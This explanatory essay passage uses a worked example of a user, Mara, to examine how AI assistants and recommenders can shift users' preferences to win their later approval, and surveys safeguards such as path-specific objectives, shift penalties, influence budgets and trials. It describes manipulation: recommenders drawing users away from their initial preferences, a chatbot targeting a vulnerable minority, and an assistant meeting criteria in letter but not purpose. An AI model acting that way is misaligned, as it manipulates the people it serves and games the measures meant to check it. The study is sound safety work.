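All three remaining judges rank the companion last, and we can see this without a common scale. When the choice is between the job and the farm, only the present Mara and the Mara after D were shaped by neither life, and both prefer the job. This method is less strict than the unanimity rule because no single self has a veto.

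Its weakness is that it ignores the only judge who knows each life from the inside. A very good life that outsiders can't appreciate would get the same row of ones as the companion. Low marks from the other selves are therefore a reason to examine how the approval would arise, but they don't prove it would be undeserved.

A developer could defeat this method, as it could a vote among the later selves, by offering several nearly identical companions. The assistant would therefore have to group similar options before deciding which judges to leave out. Most of the judges are also predictions, and nobody can check what the selves Mara never becomes would have said.

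### Giving no credit for changing the evaluator

Another approach leaves the later approval out of the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an AI system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate interference can easily do harm. Users' preferences are one of their main examples. The paper uses a causal diagram with arrows from the system's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. If a chain of arrows runs from the action through the user's preferences to the reward, the system can gain by changing those preferences.

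A path-specific objective removes this gain by scoring an action a as

U(the world as a would change it, the delicate part as it would develop under a default action).

In a toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

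For Mara, the delicate part is her values. If the default is that the assistant does nothing and she stays in her job, the assistant rates every option by the values she would have after S, which gives 7 for the job, 3 for the farm and 1 for the companion. The companion's 10 doesn't count, so its maker would gain nothing by raising it to 100. The farm's 9 doesn't count either, even if part of it comes from what she would learn there.

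A designer could try to give the farm credit for that part by treating only Mara's values as delicate, and her knowledge of farm life as an ordinary fact about the world. The diagram would then have to separate what she learns from what she comes to value. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real situations are hard to divide into the parts such a diagram needs, and that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

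The score also describes a Mara who will never exist, one who lives with the companion but has the values of someone who stayed in her job. Experiments can't identify such quantities, except for effects within a single step, so designers have to calculate them in a simulation or make further assumptions.

A correct score wouldn't guarantee that the assistant leaves Mara's values unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommender systems that earned a reward for each click. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. An assistant might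 suggest the companion only for its skill at managing diaries, and Mara might still drift away from her friends.

The incentive can also come back when developers choose between models. In the ice cream example, an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path. Its average ordinary reward is 1.43, compared with 1 for the agent that makes no mistakes. A developer who chose between them by ordinary reward would pick the agent that sometimes acts at random. The recommender experiment avoided this because Farquhar and colleagues also used the path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy and which to replace. An assistant's developers would also have to stop choosing models by how satisfied the users are.

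### Penalising predicted shifts

Some of the researchers who devised the examples of Bob and Derek had earlier proposed making a system pay for the changes it causes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They then score the recommender's choices by three sets of preferences:

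- those that users have at the time, after the recommender has influenced them;
- those they started with;
- those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which stands in for having no recommender.

The recommender maximises a weighted sum of the three. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table shows the results for recommenders that planned ahead, with equal weights in the penalised version.

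| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not penalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender got high engagement, but its choices scored slightly negative by people's initial preferences. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% but made the choices much better by the other two standards.

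With equal weights and Mara's values after S as the baseline, this score is 7 + 6 + 7 = 20 for the job, 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 for the farm and 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 for the companion. The companion's score still rises somewhat if it wins her over, which would not happen under a path-specific objective. If the maker could raise her later rating of the companion above 18, the companion would come first.

The penalty also depends on accurate predictions. Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised recommender using only their learned model of users. The model estimated the recommender's total score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. It still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher. The researchers had designed the simulation so that some preferences were more rewarding for the recommender than others, and it would gain by shifting them. They acknowledge that real users are more complicated,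 and that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless or good changes.

Both methods also treat the baseline as acceptable. Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline without intervention helps limit manipulation, but isn't useful when someone's existing course already involves harm such as addiction. If Mara's job were driving her to drink, both methods would protect the values she would hold as she kept drinking.

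### Criteria the earlier self writes down

Before trying anything, Mara could write down what would count as success or failure. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their actions with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals for them. Writing the criteria in her own words would be one way for Mara to give this consent.

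Farquhar and colleagues describe a cruder version, a proposal to learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the system according to the frozen copy. Mara's frozen copy would always rate the farm at 4. Written criteria can leave more room for her preferences to change. She might write that the move will have succeeded if she finds the work absorbing and has people to turn to, even if she no longer cares about the law. She might also decide to count the companion as a failure if she goes a month without seeing a friend, even if she no longer minds.

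The "even if" clauses stop the decision from ratifying itself because they specify in advance which later feelings the assistant should not rely on. By these criteria, the companion would probably fail and the farm could succeed, although she now rates both below her job. The Turnaway Study suggests that she shouldn't treat regret alone as failure.

The drawback is that Mara can't write criteria for benefits she can't yet imagine. If the best thing about the farm were something she hadn't thought of, the assistant could report that the move had failed even though she was flourishing. The criteria therefore work better as warnings to discuss with her than as a final score.

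The criteria can also fail if the assistant meets their wording but not their purpose. It could arrange one short coffee with a friend each month and let every other friendship lapse. If it helped her write the criteria, it could steer her towards ones that the companion would easily meet. She could reduce this risk by writing them before she discusses the options with it and giving a copy to someone else.

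Mara also needs a rule for changing her criteria. If she can edit them whenever she likes, the Mara who lives with the companion will delete the line about friends, but banning edits would bind her to them permanently. She could allow changes but delay them for three months and keep the old version on record. That would stop a passing mood from removing a safeguard, but it wouldn't stop a lasting change of values from doing so.

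### Judges whom the decision has not changed

An old friend whose values the decision doesn't change can see whether Mara still comes to dinner, whether she seems well, and whether her account of why her friendships ended is true. The friend's observations are useful evidence against the companion if it has been replacing people in her life, and may be useful evidence for the farm if she is thriving there.

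People who are independent of the decision can still be biased. Mara's colleagues may want her to stay because they would have to take over her cases, and her friends may want her to stay in the city. They may also judge her new life by their own tastes. Asking them what they have observed is safer than asking which life she should prefer.

People who have already tried these lives can tell her things her friends can't, but the assistant has to choose them carefully. Suppose 100 people took up the companion three years ago. Forty still use it, and 38 of them say they were right to start. Of the 60 who gave it up, 15 say the same. An assistant that asked only current users would report 95% approval, but approval among everyone who started is 53%. It should also ask people who considered the companion and decided against it, since they may be just as pleased with their choice.

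Their choice has changed many of these people, so Mara will learn more from how they describe their lives than from whether they think they chose well. She could ask how often they see their friends, what happened when the service was unavailable, and what they used to enjoy but no longer do. If a satisfied user says she has stopped seeing friends and doesn't miss them, Mara learns that she may lose touch with her own friends and that she may come not to mind.

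This takes time and requires people to share private details, and it becomes harder as a product spreads. Kanwal and Tran note that people's preferences evolve together through shared surroundings and social feedback. If most of Mara's friends have companions too, they may find nothing odd in her cancelling dinner, and she will have few people left to ask whose judgment hasn't also changed.

### Trials and the wish to go back

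When the assistant is unsure what Mara will want, it could recommend steps she can reverse. Kanwal and Tran call a related requirement "empowerment under uncertainty". The less confident a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should favour actions that preserve that person's ability to shape their own future. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions influence which future states they can reach.

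This suggests that Mara visit the farm for a month while keeping her job, and try the companion on a short subscription that doesn't give the system control of her diary. Kanwal and Tran add that counting her options in the world is not enough, because a system can also narrow what she is able to believe or want.

Suppose her firm agrees to hold her job open for a year while she lives with the companion. Over that year, her rating of the job falls steadily from 6 to 3, and her rating of the companion rises steadily from 1 to 10. After five months she rates both at 4.75, and from then on she prefers the companion. She might therefore use the offer only in the first five months, although it lasts a year.

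If she also changed steadily on the farm, she would stop wanting to return in less than three months. When she stops wanting to return therefore doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. A trial that requires her to ask to leave is weak protection in both cases.

Trials work better if they end automatically and Mara has to spend some time away before renewing. A break should give brief shifts in value priorities, like those Rahman and colleagues measured, time to fade, but it won't reverse a lasting change. She may also renew just because she misses the companion, so she should check her written criteria and talk to a friend before deciding.

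A trial can also be too short for the benefits of a good change to appear. In Levitt's coin-toss study, they became clear only in the later survey. If Mara left the farm after one cold, lonely month, she might learn only that moving is hard. And some decisions, such as becoming a parent, don't allow a trial at all.

### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence gives the assistant a budget for changing Mara's preferences. It starts by measuring how far she is from where she would have been under a baseline policy:

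Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t stands for her preferences at time t, π is the assistant's policy and π₀ is the baseline policy. E means an average over the ways things might turn out, and d is a measure of distance. The assistant may use a policy only if it meets two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

B is the total budget, and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

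Suppose the baseline is that Mara stays in her job, and d adds up the differences between her three ratings. After G, her ratings differ from those after S by 5 for the job, 6 for the farm and 0 for the companion, a gap of 11. After D, the gap is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. If each gap grows evenly over a year, the quarterly figures are:

| Option | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
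| Farm (G) | 2.75 | 5.5 | 8.25 | 11 | 27.5 |
| Companion (D) | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 14 | 35 |

With a budget of 30 and a maximum gap of 12, the assistant may recommend the farm but not the companion. This result depends on counting only one year. If Mara stays on the farm and her values stop changing, each further quarter adds 11, and the total reaches 38.5 after five quarters. Any lasting change will eventually use up any fixed budget, so the designer has to decide when a change stops counting against the budget.

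Kanwal and Tran present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far Mara's preferences are from the baseline. If she became devoted to the farm in a single week, her gap of 11 would be within the limit of 12, but if she drifted to a gap of 14 over ten years, she would exceed it. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare her preferences at each step with those at the step before.

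Comparing averages leaves another gap in the protection. Suppose an assistant has an even chance of making Mara five points fonder of the companion or five points less fond of it. Her expected rating would be the same as under the baseline, so Δ would be zero, even though the assistant was certain to change her. Measuring the distance from the baseline in each case, and then averaging those distances, would catch this.

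An advantage of a budget is that no one has to decide in advance which values are best. But as the examples of Bob and Diana showed, the size of a change doesn't determine whether it is good. Kanwal and Tran leave designers to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the limits. If Mara's developer also sells companions, it has a reason to set B at 40.

Another of their constraints, "epistemic integrity", requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase on average. Selected testimonials could violate this even if they shifted Mara's preferences only slightly, so the constraint covers cases that the budget misses. It would not exclude a companion that won her over without giving her any false beliefs.

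### Forecasts instead of recommendations

An assistant that expects a decision to change Mara's values could tell her so and leave the choice to her. Carroll and colleagues designed their method of predicting preference shifts so that developers could examine the shifts before releasing a recommender. A developer could adapt it to show users how their own preferences might change.

The assistant's wording matters because an accurate forecast can still sound like a recommendation. "People who do this usually love it" may accurately describe life with the companion, but so may "people who do this usually stop seeing their friends, and stop minding." From the second wording, Mara can see which of her present concerns she might lose and decide whether she is willing to lose them.

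The assistant also needs a rule for when to withhold a recommendation. It could recommend one option over another only if the present Mara and the selves that the two options would produce all prefer it. No pair of Mara's options meets this condition. The assistant could still recommend a cheaper train to the farm or a better employment contract, because her present and possible future selves would probably agree on those choices.

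Such a rule leaves people without a recommendation on the decisions they find hardest. Someone who came for advice may turn to a less careful system that will give it.

Withholding a recommendation doesn't remove the assistant's influence either. Kanwal and Tran's model separates what a system does from how it interacts with a person. The interaction includes how the system presents information, frames the options and asks questions, all of which designers and institutions control. They also review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. When the assistant asks Mara to rate the companion, it may therefore help create the preference the rating is meant to measure.

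### Keeping affected users' approval out of training

Even if the methods above protect Mara from one recommendation, her later approval could still train the model to give others the same advice. Developers could prevent this by excluding from training any ratings by users whose values the advice may have changed. Mara's 10 for the companion would then stay in her own record but would not be used to reward the model.

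The exclusion would have to cover more than thumbs-up ratings. If Mara renews her subscription, talks to the companion every day and recommends it to friends, a developer who selects models by any of these measures still rewards the change. The same goes for written reviews that human annotators read before rating a model's advice.

Developers would also lose information. People who have lived with a recommendation are often the first to discover its practical faults, such as a farm contract that is hard to leave. Keeping their complaints and discarding their praise would teach a model that any advice about a major decision is risky, so it might refuse to discuss such decisions. Developers could keep specific facts from both the complaints and the praise, such as whether the contract was accurate, and discard only overall approval.

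The affected users are hard to identify because those who have changed most may not notice. Filtering whole topics, such as careers and relationships, would be safer but also remove ordinary questions about application letters. Even a good filter may miss enough people to matter, because a chatbot can learn to target a small minority of users, as one did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

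Other methods keep the ratings but try to break the link between an action and the approval it produces. In "decoupled approval", which Farquhar and colleagues describe, a system takes one action but receives feedback on a different one that it might have taken. If the assistant recommended the companion, the developer would train the assistant on Mara's opinion of some other possible recommendation. This helps if living with the companion affects only her opinion of the companion. But living with it would also lower her rating of the farm to 2, so it would influence her feedback on other advice too.

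A developer could also have systems swap users, so that none benefits for long from the tastes it has shaped. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version devised by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in which each recommender moved to a different set of users at every step. Because the recommenders eventually returned to earlier users, swapping weakened the incentive to shape tastes but did not remove it. At first, swapping slowed both learning and the drift in preferences. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift. An assistant that never stayed with one user would also lose the knowledge that makes it useful to Mara.

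### Rules that developers publish

Developers can also write rules for how their models should behave. The standard for reliance in Anthropic's constitution is what a user would endorse on reflection. For Mara, that could refer to her judgment today, after a month's trial, or after years with the companion.

A rule could specify when and under what conditions a user's endorsement counts. Like the double test of Mara's earlier and later selves, it could allow heavy reliance on the system if the user accepts that reliance beforehand, after seeing a forecast of how it may change them, and accepts it again after a break from the system.

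The effect of such a rule depends on how the developer uses it. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the constitution is part of the training process and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but Claude's outputs may not always follow it. OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A rule in either document could specify whose endorsement a model should consider, but the developer would still have to check that ratings and sales don't reward the model for breaking it.

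### Which safeguards combine and which conflict

Several of these safeguards make up for one another's weaknesses. Before a trial, Mara can write criteria and read a forecast. During it, a friend can check the criteria that depend on facts, and the automatic expiry each month gives her a reason to review them. A break before she renews removes some short-lived influence. These steps would let her discover that she loves the farm, while making it harder for the companion to rely on her no longer wanting to leave.

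Trials fit less well with an influence budget or a no-action baseline. Mara visits the farm partly to find out whether it will change her, but the budget counts that change against the assistant and the baseline gives no credit for it. A designer could exempt changes that Mara agreed to beforehand. That exemption would need its own safeguard, because an assistant could get her agreement in small steps that each looked harmless.

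Listening to later selves also seems to conflict with excluding their approval from training. The conflict is smaller if developers separate advice from reward. People who have lived with the companion can tell Mara what it was like, and she can weigh their testimony as she likes, but developers should not reward the model for their enthusiasm. Her written criteria conflict more directly with her later judgment. If she breaks the criterion about seeing friends and says it no longer matters, the assistant has to decide whether to keep warning her, which it can't settle by collecting more data.

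Consulting possible selves, penalising shifts, applying a budget and giving forecasts all require a good model of how each option would change Mara. The hardest conflict is that the same model would help an assistant find the option she would be most certain to endorse afterwards. Carroll and colleagues used their learned model of users to train both the penalised recommender and the unpenalised one, which learned to draw simulated users away from their initial preferences. A developer that builds such a model as a safeguard therefore has to keep it away from any system that gains from users' approval.
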